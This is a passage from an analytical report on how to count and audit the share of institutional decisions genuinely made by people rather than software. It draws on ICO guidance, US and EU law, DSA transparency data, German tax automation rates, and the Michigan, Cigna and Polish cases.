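The draft is less exact about how much thought is enough. In another example, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has repeatedly been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement, but doesn't specify whether the manager asked why the employee was late or only confirmed that the number of late arrivals had passed the limit. Two auditors who followed the guidance could reasonably disagree about whether a manager who only confirmed the number was meaningfully involved.

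The final version may settle such cases. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the ICO plans to publish the final guidance in winter 2026, according to its list of guidance in development. In October, the regulator was still asking companies for evidence about AI agents for the statutory code that is to follow (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

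Ministers could also change the definition under Article 22D, which lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. New regulations alone could then raise or lower an institution's human share from one year to the next. Anyone who tracks the figure over time should write down the test they started with and keep applying it, even if they also report a second figure under the current law.

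The American privacy group EPIC objects that the guidance covers an "extremely narrow area", namely decisions that have consequential effects and no meaningful human involvement. This is a fair objection to any count based on this test. A caseworker may review a claim conscientiously while the software's recommendation sways her towards refusing it. A single yes-or-no test would count that decision as human and leave no record of the software's influence.

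### Green candidates and red candidates

*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's study of more than 30 employers, reports that most of them believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions. The tools typically scored candidates on written applications or skills tests, using weights the recruiter had set. Hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went to the next stage. The employers argued that this amounted to meaningful involvement.

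The ICO disagreed, because the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

In the ICO's main case study, a tool labels each candidate green, amber or red, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she rubber-stamps the red candidates' rejections, which are therefore solely automated. A person made the decisions about the green candidates in the same recruitment round.

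An employer therefore can't classify a recruitment process as a whole. Suppose the manager has 200 candidates, of whom 40 are green, 60 amber and 100 red. She studies all the green applications and 20 of the amber ones, glances at the rest, and puts ten green candidates through. She has signed all 200 decisions but considered only 60, so the human share is 100% by signature and 30% by consideration.

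Even the 30% hides a large difference between successful and rejected candidates. She considered all ten who went through, but only 50 of the 190 she rejected, or 26%. The rejected candidates, who have the most reason to want a human decision, were much less likely to have had one. It would be sensible for institutions that rank people to publish the share separately for favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

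The ICO contrasts this manager with a recruiter who also uses a ranking tool but goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, weighs them with other material such as CVs, and then decides. This counts as meaningful involvement, so the regulator doesn't object to scoring itself. Employers can either review every candidate this way or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

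Managers and psychologists help to design and configure the tools, but the ICO does not count this as involvement in a candidate's rejection, even though some employers might argue that it shaped the scores. The ICO treats the design of any other system the same way.

The ICO's *Key findings* calls the study's results a snapshot and notes that the work looked at organisations' processes, not at what happened to candidates. But the study still makes surveys of human oversight harder to trust. In government research cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would presumably have given similar answers. Recruiters are sometimes more candid. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking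 company Zinc, 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

### American definitions start from the software

The test in European law is what the person did, while the test in several American laws is how much the software contributed. The choice of words has had large practical effects.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. Employers who use one must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules define the quoted phrase more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, limiting it to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgment. An employer who says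 the score was one of several equally weighted factors is not covered.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, the researchers could not tell whether an employer that posted neither used no such tool, had classified its tool as outside the law, or was breaking the law. The low numbers are what one would expect if many employers had decided that the law didn't cover their tools, but they don't prove it.

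A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that some employers that published no notices may have been violating the law. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A count of automated hiring decisions based on employers' published notices, or on the agency's findings, would have been far too low.

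Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, sets a broader test. It covers an AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one, which means the system generates something that assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome, even if other factors weigh more. Legislators postponed the start date from February to June 2026 and expected to revisit the text before then, so the original wording is more useful as a model for counting decisions than as a guide to what Colorado businesses must now do.

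Under that wording, all 10,000 decisions at the invented office would count as AI decisions, because the software either closed the case or made a recommendation that could change the result. But people signed 4,000 of those decisions and may have reviewed many of them properly. The human share and the share with substantial AI influence can therefore add up to more than 100%, so subtracting one from the total doesn't give the other.

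California went back towards the European approach. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology, which state officials approved in September 2025, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These three conditions resemble the ICO's. An earlier draft of the rules would also have covered technology that substantially assists people. Businesses that already use technology covered by the final rules for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

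Many newer state laws focus on particular sectors. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts them by how much they require of the person involved. Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice requires only some "human involvement" in critical decisions, and Kentucky's 2025 law on public bodies makes human review depend on the level of risk or how the AI is used. Khan regards these as the least demanding versions. Some bills only require companies to report whether a person took part. Others drop the duty to disclose the use of AI once any person has reviewed the result, which Khan calls an "escape clause" because a cursory look is enough to avoid disclosure.

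Stronger versions of the test specify who must review a decision or what work the reviewer must do. A 2026 Washington state law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Texas had gone further in 2025, prohibiting any use of algorithms to deny such benefits. A 2026 California bill, SB 947, would require an employer's reviewer to compile evidence about a worker independently of the algorithm's recommendation.

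Of these, the Californian bill comes closest to testing whether the outcome depended on the person's judgment. A reviewer with her own evidence can use it to challenge the recommendation, and an auditor can check whether that evidence exists. But the office saves little time if somebody has to investigate every case as though the software had not already done so. Khan also describes an earlier version of another Californian bill, on critical infrastructure, that would have barred companies from using performance metrics that may pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. That would have addressed the problem of the caseworker whose manager discourages overrides, which most of the other wordings don't cover.

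### Oversight as a design duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design and build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

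Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and benefits.

Article 14 is valuable because a person can't change an outcome, however well trained she is, if the software gives her no way to do so. An auditor can also check compliance once for a whole system by examining the screens, permissions and instructions. But a system can meet every requirement while its users accept each recommendation unread. Compliance is therefore evidence that people could have changed the outcomes, but not that they considered any particular case.

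### Control without anyone looking at the case

All of these tests depend on whether a person was close to the individual decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reject that starting point in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which they wrote largely with autonomous weapons in mind. They argue that a person can be close to a decision without controlling it, as when a soldier presses a button based on information he can't assess. People can also control an outcome they had no direct part in, if the system meets two conditions.

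The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose the invented office's managers want to refuse claims from people with too much income, but not from people whose income looks high only because of a one-off redundancy payment. Software that refuses both groups fails to track the managers' reasons. It would track them better if it distinguished the two groups, even if no caseworker saw the claims.

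The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who has helped design or use the system to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others can legitimately hold her responsible for its effects. If the office bought its software from a company that has since closed, and none of the office's managers understands how the software averages incomes, tracing fails, no matter how many caseworkers sign the results.

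The two conditions explain some intuitions that the other tests don't. A simple rule that pays every eligible household a winter fuel grant seems to be under human control, even though nobody considers each household. But a rushed caseworker who signs refusals she can't explain doesn't seem to be in control, despite being in the loop. The account also draws attention to designers and managers, who may influence outcomes far more than caseworkers do.

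However, this test has serious problems as a way of counting decisions. Somebody has to decide whose reasons the system should track, and a minister who wants to cut spending may have different reasons from a caseworker who wants to prevent hardship. Tracking also comes in degrees and applies to a system's behaviour over many cases, so it doesn't classify each decision as human or AI. And an institution could automate every decision and still report complete human control because it had one well-informed manager.

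Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept the ICO's view that a designer takes no part in a particular decision and still hold that the designer helps to keep that decision under human control. It therefore makes sense for an auditor to assess tracking and tracing once for each system and report the result beside the human share. The auditor could begin by submitting test claims that differ only in a fact that ought to matter, such as the redundancy payment, and by asking for the name of someone who can explain the results.

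### Which test to use for the count

The best headline figure is probably the share genuinely reviewed, meaning the proportion of decisions in which an audit finds meaningful human involvement. It excludes approvals that people click through without review, but still counts decisions in which a careful caseworker agrees with accurate software. Regulators in Britain, the EU and now California have also described what meaningful involvement requires in roughly compatible terms, which makes it harder for an institution to invent a more convenient definition.

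Reports should put the share of decisions that people signed and the share they changed next to the headline figure, the share they genuinely reviewed. The first two are easier to establish, and they limit what the headline figure can be. In the invented office, people signed 40% of decisions and changed 1.2%. If every change followed a proper review and no automatic outcome had one, the share genuinely reviewed must be between 1.2% and 40%.

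## Counting from records who or what completed each case

The share of decisions signed by a person is the easiest figure to produce, because most institutions already keep the necessary records. A case management system normally stores when a case closed and which account closed it. An analyst can therefore count the decisions completed by people and divide by the total, without interviewing staff or reopening files. The figure's reliability depends mostly on what the system stores and whether it records those details automatically or relies on staff to enter them.

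### What a log needs to contain

A log is a list of events, with one row for each step in a case. The table shows the nine fields an auditor would want, filled in for three claims at the invented benefits office.

| Case | 2041 | 2042 | 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Decision | Decision | Decision |
| Actor | Software | Caseworker 17 | Caseworker 17 |
| System version | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Recommendation | None shown to staff | Refuse | Approve |
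| Time shown | None | 10:05:12 | 10:20:03 |
| Time decided | 02:14:07 | 10:19:40 | 10:20:07 |
| Final outcome | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Reason | Income above limit | High income was a one-off redundancy payment | None entered |

To calculate the share of decisions signed by a person, the analyst needs only the case, the step and the actor. She keeps the decision row for each claim, which leaves 10,000 rows for the month. Software is the actor in 6,000 and a caseworker in 4,000, so the share is 40%.

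The other fields take up little storage and make later checks possible. An analyst can find the 120 overrides by comparing the recommendation with the final outcome. The two times show that Caseworker 17 spent about 14 minutes on claim 2042 and four seconds on claim 2043, although a closer audit is needed to establish whether she considered either of them. If the share suddenly changes, the analyst can use the system version to check whether new software arrived in the same week. An auditor can compare the written reason with the file.

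Counting all the rows in a log, instead of only the decision rows, can understate the share of decisions made by people. Suppose the office's log has one row for each of the four stages of a claim, from fetching the records to sending the letter, and software does everything except the 4,000 decisions that caseworkers sign. With 10,000 claims, the log has 40,000 rows, and an analyst who counted them all would report a human share of 10%. Splitting the log by stage shows that people sign 40% of the decisions and carry out none of the other three stages.

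Many systems also overwrite old entries, which can hide automated decisions. Suppose 100 of the 200 claimants whom the software refused on its own complain, and a caseworker approves their claims. A system that keeps only the latest outcome loses those 100 refusals. Its records then contain 1,060 refusals, 960 of them signed by caseworkers, so people appear to have signed 91% of refusals when the true figure is 83%. Because the software's mistakes are the entries most likely to be lost, a log should add a new row for each correction and keep the original.

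### What the EU's AI Act would preserve

European law will soon require some of this logging, but not enough to count human decisions. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several of the Act's main obligations. The logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

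The Act describes what the logs are for but mostly leaves their contents open. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, they should help people identify risks and monitor a system both after its sale and while it is in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises developers to work out which data to record from the system's purpose and their own assessment of its risks, because the Act gives no specific guidance.

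The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act does not require that last item, the actor field, for a system that recommends refusing somebody's benefits. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, lists these minimum contents as though they applied to every high-risk system, so some firms may log more than they have to.

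Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An auditor examining the whole year in December could find that the office has lawfully deleted all its logs from before June.

These logs are also hard to use for calculating a human share because the logging duty applies to the AI system, and the decision is often made outside it. The invented office could have a complete record of its software's 4,000 recommendations to caseworkers while the caseworkers enter their decisions in a separate program that the Act doesn't cover. An auditor would then have to match the two sets of records, which is only possible if both systems use the same case numbers.

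### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The largest public count by route concerns social media posts and online shopping. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict something a user has posted, or suspend the user's account, must give that user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions fully automated.

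The other 57% combines decisions labelled partially automated with those labelled not automated, so it is not the share made by people. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which tells platforms how to submit their statements, requires them to choose one of three labels: fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The list of fields does not define these labels, although a separate yes-or-no field records whether software first detected the content.

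Under the same labels, the 6,000 claims that software closes alone in the invented office are fully automated. The 4,000 that go to caseworkers with a recommendation are presumably partially automated, and none are "not automated". The office could then report a human share of 40% if it counts partially automated claims as human decisions, or 0% if it counts only claims in which software had no part.

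The database also lacks several fields from the log described above. Platforms state the facts and grounds for a decision, but no field identifies the person or software version involved or records what the software recommended. The form has fields for the dates of the content and the decision but not for the time of day, so nobody outside the platform can tell whether a moderator spent an hour or two seconds on a decision.

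Another problem with the 43% is that a few companies submit most of the statements behind it. Maynard points out in *DSA statements of reasons* that Google Shopping alone submits the large majority, almost entirely about product listings it has removed. If it supplied 60% of all statements, for instance, and labelled 20% of its own decisions fully automated, the other platforms would have fully automated 78% of theirs. If it labelled 70% of its decisions fully automated, the others would have fully automated about 3%. Most people who read the 43% figure probably assume it describes decisions about posts and accounts, but they can learn very little about those from it.

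### Checking the platforms' labels

Outsiders can, however, examine the database, which is a great advantage. A presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, introduced a tool for downloading, filtering and counting the records. Large platforms must also publish transparency reports with totals for the same activity. The Commission has standardised these reports and announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that researchers could now check the two sources against each other at scale.

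In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' first standardised reports. All eight platforms had substantial inconsistencies.

Facebook and Instagram labelled none of the roughly 237 million decisions they submitted to the database as fully automated, yet their owner, Meta, reported extensive automated moderation in its transparency reports. Anyone relying on the labels would conclude that a person took part in every decision. Meta might reserve "fully automated" for a narrower kind of decision, but readers of the database cannot tell.

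X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated. According to the dates it submitted, it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without automation. It is hard to believe that moderators acted that quickly in virtually every case. However, X may be entering the dates wrongly, in which case they are weak evidence of how it made the decisions.

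Earlier studies also found problems in X's data. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined the first 100 days of the database, in late 2023, and found the most inconsistencies in X's data. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, found that X had reported no delay for any of its decisions between March and October 2024. Two years of published criticism don't seem to have changed how X fills in the form.

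Other platforms used the labels differently. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions fully automated. Pinterest reported that people or other non-automated means detected the content in 99% of cases and that the decisions were then partially automated, but its transparency report described very high levels of fully automated moderation. Pinterest supplied 169 million of the 630 million statements. If it changed its label from "partially" to "fully", the fully automated share for all eight platforms together would rise by about 27 percentage points, even if people did exactly the same work as before.

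The comparison also showed that many decisions were missing from the database. The table gives the number of actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, which should match in the two sources.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
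| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

X submitted only about 220,000 statements in total, so its "not automated" labels cover roughly 1% of the moderation it reports elsewhere. Even if all the labels were accurate, they would be a poor guide to how X makes decisions.

Two records can also agree on the total number of decisions but disagree on how many were automated. YouTube's totals for actions against advertisements differ by less than 2% between its database entries and its report, but the proportion it attributes to automation differs enormously. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the database entries and the reports at some platforms. They gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries and one of the highest for its report.

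Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of full, partial and no automation. These would help, but platforms would still classify their own decisions and may have reasons to prefer one answer. Institutions would do better to publish the steps in each decision and let others apply the label. For example, a log can record in three fields that software detected a post, software chose the penalty, and a moderator confirmed it before it took effect. An auditor can check each field. The phrase "partially automated" could describe that case, or one in which a moderator made the whole decision after software flagged the post.

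### Tax returns that no official handles

Germany's tax offices publish an automation rate of this kind, the *Autofallquote*. An *Autofall* is a tax return that software processes from arrival to final assessment. In *Dauer der Bearbeitung von Ertragsteuererklärungen in Niedersachsen* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2024), a document of Lower Saxony's parliament, the state government defines an *Autofall* as a return processed, in principle, without any staff work worth mentioning. This category is much better than "partially automated", although someone still has to judge how much staff work is worth mentioning.

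The rates vary widely. *Bearbeitungscheck 2024*, by the taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler, gives national figures. The finance ministries of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia give state figures in *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) and *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*.

| Returns | Year of processing | Processed entirely by software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Germany | 2023 | 20.5% |
| Germany | 2024 | Just under 22% |
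| Baden-Württemberg, income tax | 2022 | 12.61% |
| Baden-Württemberg, income tax | 2023 | 12.88% |
| Baden-Württemberg, income tax | 2024 | 15.93% |
| Thuringia, employees | 2025 | About 38% |
| Thuringia, businesses, the self-employed, farmers and landlords | 2025 | 12% |

Thuringia's two rates probably differ mainly because an employee's return is simpler than a landlord's. Software handled 233,386 of the two groups' 822,377 returns, or about 28%. A state where employees filed a larger share of the returns would have a higher combined rate, even if its offices treated each type of return the same way as Thuringia's.

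The percentages also depend on risk filters that officials set. Software checks each return against these filters and passes doubtful returns to staff. According to the answer from Lower Saxony, each state sets its own filters within a range that the states have agreed nationally. Baden-Württemberg's rate rose by three percentage points in 2024, but this may be because the software improved, the returns became simpler or the state loosened its filters. States that publish a rate should also publish their filter settings, or at least the dates on which they changed.

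Officials in Thuringia probably did not decide all of the 62% of employees' returns that were not automated. The ministry explains that the risk system also allows staff to restrict their work on a return to particular points. If an official checks one unusual deduction and leaves the rest to the software, that return no longer counts as automated. The automation rate is therefore reasonably good evidence of how many returns no official examined, but much weaker evidence of how many an official decided.

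Reported percentages don't always match the reported totals. Thuringia reports 202,156 automated assessments out of 541,857 for employees, which is 37.3%, but the ministry gives "around 38 percent". For the other group, the totals give 11.1% and the ministry gives 12%. The ministry presumably divided by a slightly smaller number of returns, perhaps leaving out some that could never qualify, but it doesn't identify them. The differences are small, but they would matter more in a comparison between years if the excluded group had grown.

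Austria shows how a single step can reverse the result. In a reply published by the Austrian parliament, the government explained that software checks employees' tax returns for risks and that a caseworker then releases every case, with the option of looking more closely at any of them. If the log lists the caseworker as the actor, the human share of these decisions is 100%, compared with 62% for employees' returns in the German state of Thuringia. Yet a German official who examines one deduction may well do more than an Austrian one who presses "release", so the difference between the percentages reflects Austria's release step and shows little about who assesses the tax.

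### Michigan's fraud findings

A record of who or what decided each case also lets an institution compare how often each way of deciding goes wrong. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency learned this after it introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud without any employee taking part in the decision. The accused faced demands for repayment and heavy financial penalties.

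The agency later reviewed about 62,800 of the fraud findings from this period. Software alone had made roughly 40,200 of them, and 85% of these were wrong. Employees had been involved in the other 22,600 or so, and 44% of those were wrong.

If the agency had not known which findings belonged to which group, it could have calculated only that about 70% were wrong overall, not that the findings made by software alone were wrong almost twice as often as the others. An agency that kept this record and checked it every month could have noticed the difference while the system was still being used to accuse people.

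The cases that reached employees may have been different from the start, perhaps because the evidence of fraud was stronger, so the comparison doesn't prove that employees would have prevented half of the errors. To measure the effect of human review, the agency would have had to process similar cases both with and without it. An error rate of 44% is also very high, so an employee's presence in the log shouldn't be taken as a sign that a decision was sound. "Some part" is as vague as "partially automated", since it could include anything from a full investigation to a single click.

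### How route counts mislead

Even a complete log with no falsified entries can list the wrong actor for a decision. Batch approval is probably the easiest way for this to happen. Suppose the invented office lets a supervisor release all of the night's automatic outcomes each morning with one click. The log would show her as the actor in all 6,000, and the share signed by a person would rise from 40% to 100%. An auditor can find such batches by looking for many decisions with the same account and time, and should report them separately, with the number of decisions per click.

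Logins cause a different problem because the log identifies the account, not who or what is using it. If three caseworkers share a password, the human share will still be correct, but nobody will be able to tell which of them refused a claim. The human share will be too high if software uses an employee's account. This sometimes happens when an office automates an old system by having a program log in, fill in the forms and press the buttons. If a program using Caseworker 17's account closed 500 of the 4,000 claims, the true human share would be 35%. The closing times usually offer clues, since people take breaks and go home, while a program may close a claim every nine seconds until three in the morning. Rather than look for such clues, it is simpler to give each program its own account and not allow it to use anyone else's.

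Records can also lead to an undercount of human decisions, when people do work that a supplier sells as automation. The invented office might buy an "automated" income check from a contractor whose employees in another country read the payslips and type in the answers. The office's log would still show the outcome as software's, because the answers arrive through the same connection a program would use. If those workers settled 1,000 of the 6,000 automatic claims, people would have decided 50% of the office's claims rather than 40%. An auditor would need to read the contract, ask the supplier how many people work on the service, and check whether it slows down on public holidays. She should also count these decisions separately from the caseworkers' own, because the contractor's employees may not know what their answers are for and claimants cannot reach them.

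Finally, logs cannot record some of the work. If a manager tells a caseworker by phone to refuse a claim, the log shows the caseworker's name. If a team settles 50 difficult claims in a meeting, enters the results in a spreadsheet and uploads it overnight, the log shows the name of the upload software. Staff may also consult a chatbot that has no connection to the case system. Interviews and a few days of watching people work will uncover some of this. The auditor will find decisions that are missing from the log altogether, like the invented office's 300 lapsed claims a month, by comparing the log with the letters and payments the institution sent.

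When an auditor can't establish who or what made a decision, she should be able to record the actor as unknown. If 400 of the caseworkers' 4,000 decisions came from accounts shared by people and programs, the caseworkers' share of all decisions could be anywhere from 36% to 40%. To publish a single figure, the institution would have to guess how many of those 400 decisions people made.

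## Checking whether human review was real

The invented benefits office's log shows that caseworkers signed 4,000 decisions in a month, but not how many they properly reviewed. To find out, an auditor can examine the traces that reviewers leave, have trained raters judge a sample of reviews, and test whether caseworkers notice recommendations known to be wrong. Examining traces costs the least and is sometimes enough to answer the question.

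### Traces of a review

Review time is usually the easiest evidence to get from a log. The auditor can ask an experienced caseworker to work through a few dozen typical files properly and note the shortest time she needed. If that is three minutes, someone who approved a file in four seconds almost certainly did not read it. A long review time is weaker evidence, since a caseworker may leave a claim open while doing something else. Averages can also hide very short reviews. If half of an office's reviews take ten seconds and half take 20 minutes, the average is about ten minutes.

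Many systems also record which documents a caseworker opened. If a refusal depends on the claimant's income and nobody opened the payslips, the caseworker probably relied on the software's figure, unless her main screen already showed the payslips. Written reasons are better evidence of review when they mention something the recommendation did not. For example, a caseworker who noted that a claimant's high income was a one-off redundancy payment must have learned this from another source. The auditor should search for identical sentences across many cases and check a sample of reasons against the files, because a chat assistant can write a plausible reason in seconds.

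Workload limits how much review was possible. If the invented office's caseworkers have 1,000 hours a month for their 4,000 reviews, they can spend an average of at most 15 minutes on each. This calculation needs only a staff rota and a count of cases, not a log.

Finally, the auditor should find out how much harder it is for a caseworker to override the AI's recommendation than to accept it. If she overrides it, she may need a supervisor's approval, have to write a justification that isn't required for accepting, or miss a target. Even small inconveniences can discourage overrides, and an auditor can measure them by timing an acceptance and an override of the same claim.

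### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about such traces concerns Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the system sends it to a Cigna doctor to sign the denial. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

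According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

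Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a later court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

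The workload figures put an upper limit on review time without relying on the disputed average. One doctor's scorecard showed 121,000 claims for January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so even a doctor who spent eight hours a day only on claims would have had less than ten seconds for each. This assumes the scorecard counted individual denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica it did. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

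Ten seconds might be enough to compare two codes, so the dispute is partly about what a medical review has to include. One denied claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. An outside doctor who later read the patient's medical record found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A reviewer who only compared codes, however carefully, would have had little chance of finding the test justified.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm to deny claims. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for wrongly denied benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was necessary. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with that wording, according to Courthouse News'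 *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was deciding only whether the patients had stated a plausible case, not whether their account was true.

The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties proposed March 2027 for finishing their arguments about whether the case could proceed as a class action. The documents may show how long the reviews took and what the doctors saw. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

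### Poland's unemployment profiles

A Polish system used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Counsellors changed the software's result in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska.

Disagreeing took effort because a counsellor had to type a justification for each change. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions if somebody later questioned their decision. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had not set out in law which data the scheme could use.

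Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors influenced the profiles by exercising a good deal of judgment before the software produced a result. Counsellors put questions in their own words, skipped some of them, and chose the set answers that best matched what the person had said. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if she thought it was hygiene. Staff at the same office described making sure that some homeless people ended up in the third profile, which offered the least help, whatever their answers would have scored.

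A count of overrides would miss the judgment staff use when they enter the facts. That judgment helps shape these profiles, though it doesn't necessarily make them fairer. An auditor should therefore examine how staff enter the facts, and perhaps have two caseworkers enter the same interview separately to see whether the software returns the same result.

### Why a low override rate proves little

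Even where staff have no influence over the inputs, a low override rate could reflect either accurate software or inattentive reviewers. The expected number of overrides is

overrides = N × [e × c + (1 − e) × m]

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share of them that are wrong, c is the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, and m is the chance that she mistakenly overrides a correct one. The institution's records usually contain only N and the total number of overrides, which leaves three unknowns.

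The invented office's 120 overrides in 4,000 reviews, or 3%, could have come from any of these offices.

| Possible office | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Mistaken overrides | Total overrides | Errors that got through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate software, careful caseworkers | 133 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 13 |
| Inaccurate software, inattentive caseworkers | 1,200 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1,080 |
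| Accurate software, confused caseworkers | 80 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 40 |

In the last of these offices, the caseworkers do more harm than good, because they correct 40 errors and introduce 80 new ones.

Comparisons of override rates over time have the same problem. If overrides fall from 3% to 1% after a software update, the update may have removed two-thirds of the errors, or caseworkers may have begun to trust the software too much. An institution can't fix this by setting a minimum override rate, because caseworkers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

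Appeals don't supply the missing evidence either, because many people never appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would challenge a PXDX denial. A small number of successful appeals could mean that few denials were wrong or that few people had the energy to contest a bill of a few hundred dollars.

Override rates still help auditors choose which cases to examine. If nine caseworkers each override about 3% of similar claims and a tenth caseworker has overridden none in a year, the auditor should examine more of that caseworker's decisions. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO's 2019 post also called for regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system.

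### Auditing a sample of reviews

To estimate how many of the 4,000 reviews were genuine, the auditor can have people judge each review in a random sample. She should draw the sample from cases that closed before she announced the audit, because caseworkers may review more carefully once they know about it.

The raters need a written rubric that lists conditions and the evidence that satisfies them. This one turns the definition of meaningful human involvement into six checks.

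| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The review came before the decision took effect | Log times for the review and for the letter or payment |
| The caseworker could change the outcome | Her permissions in the system, and past overrides that managers let stand |
| She was competent to judge the case | Training records, and an explanation in her own words of what the software can get wrong |
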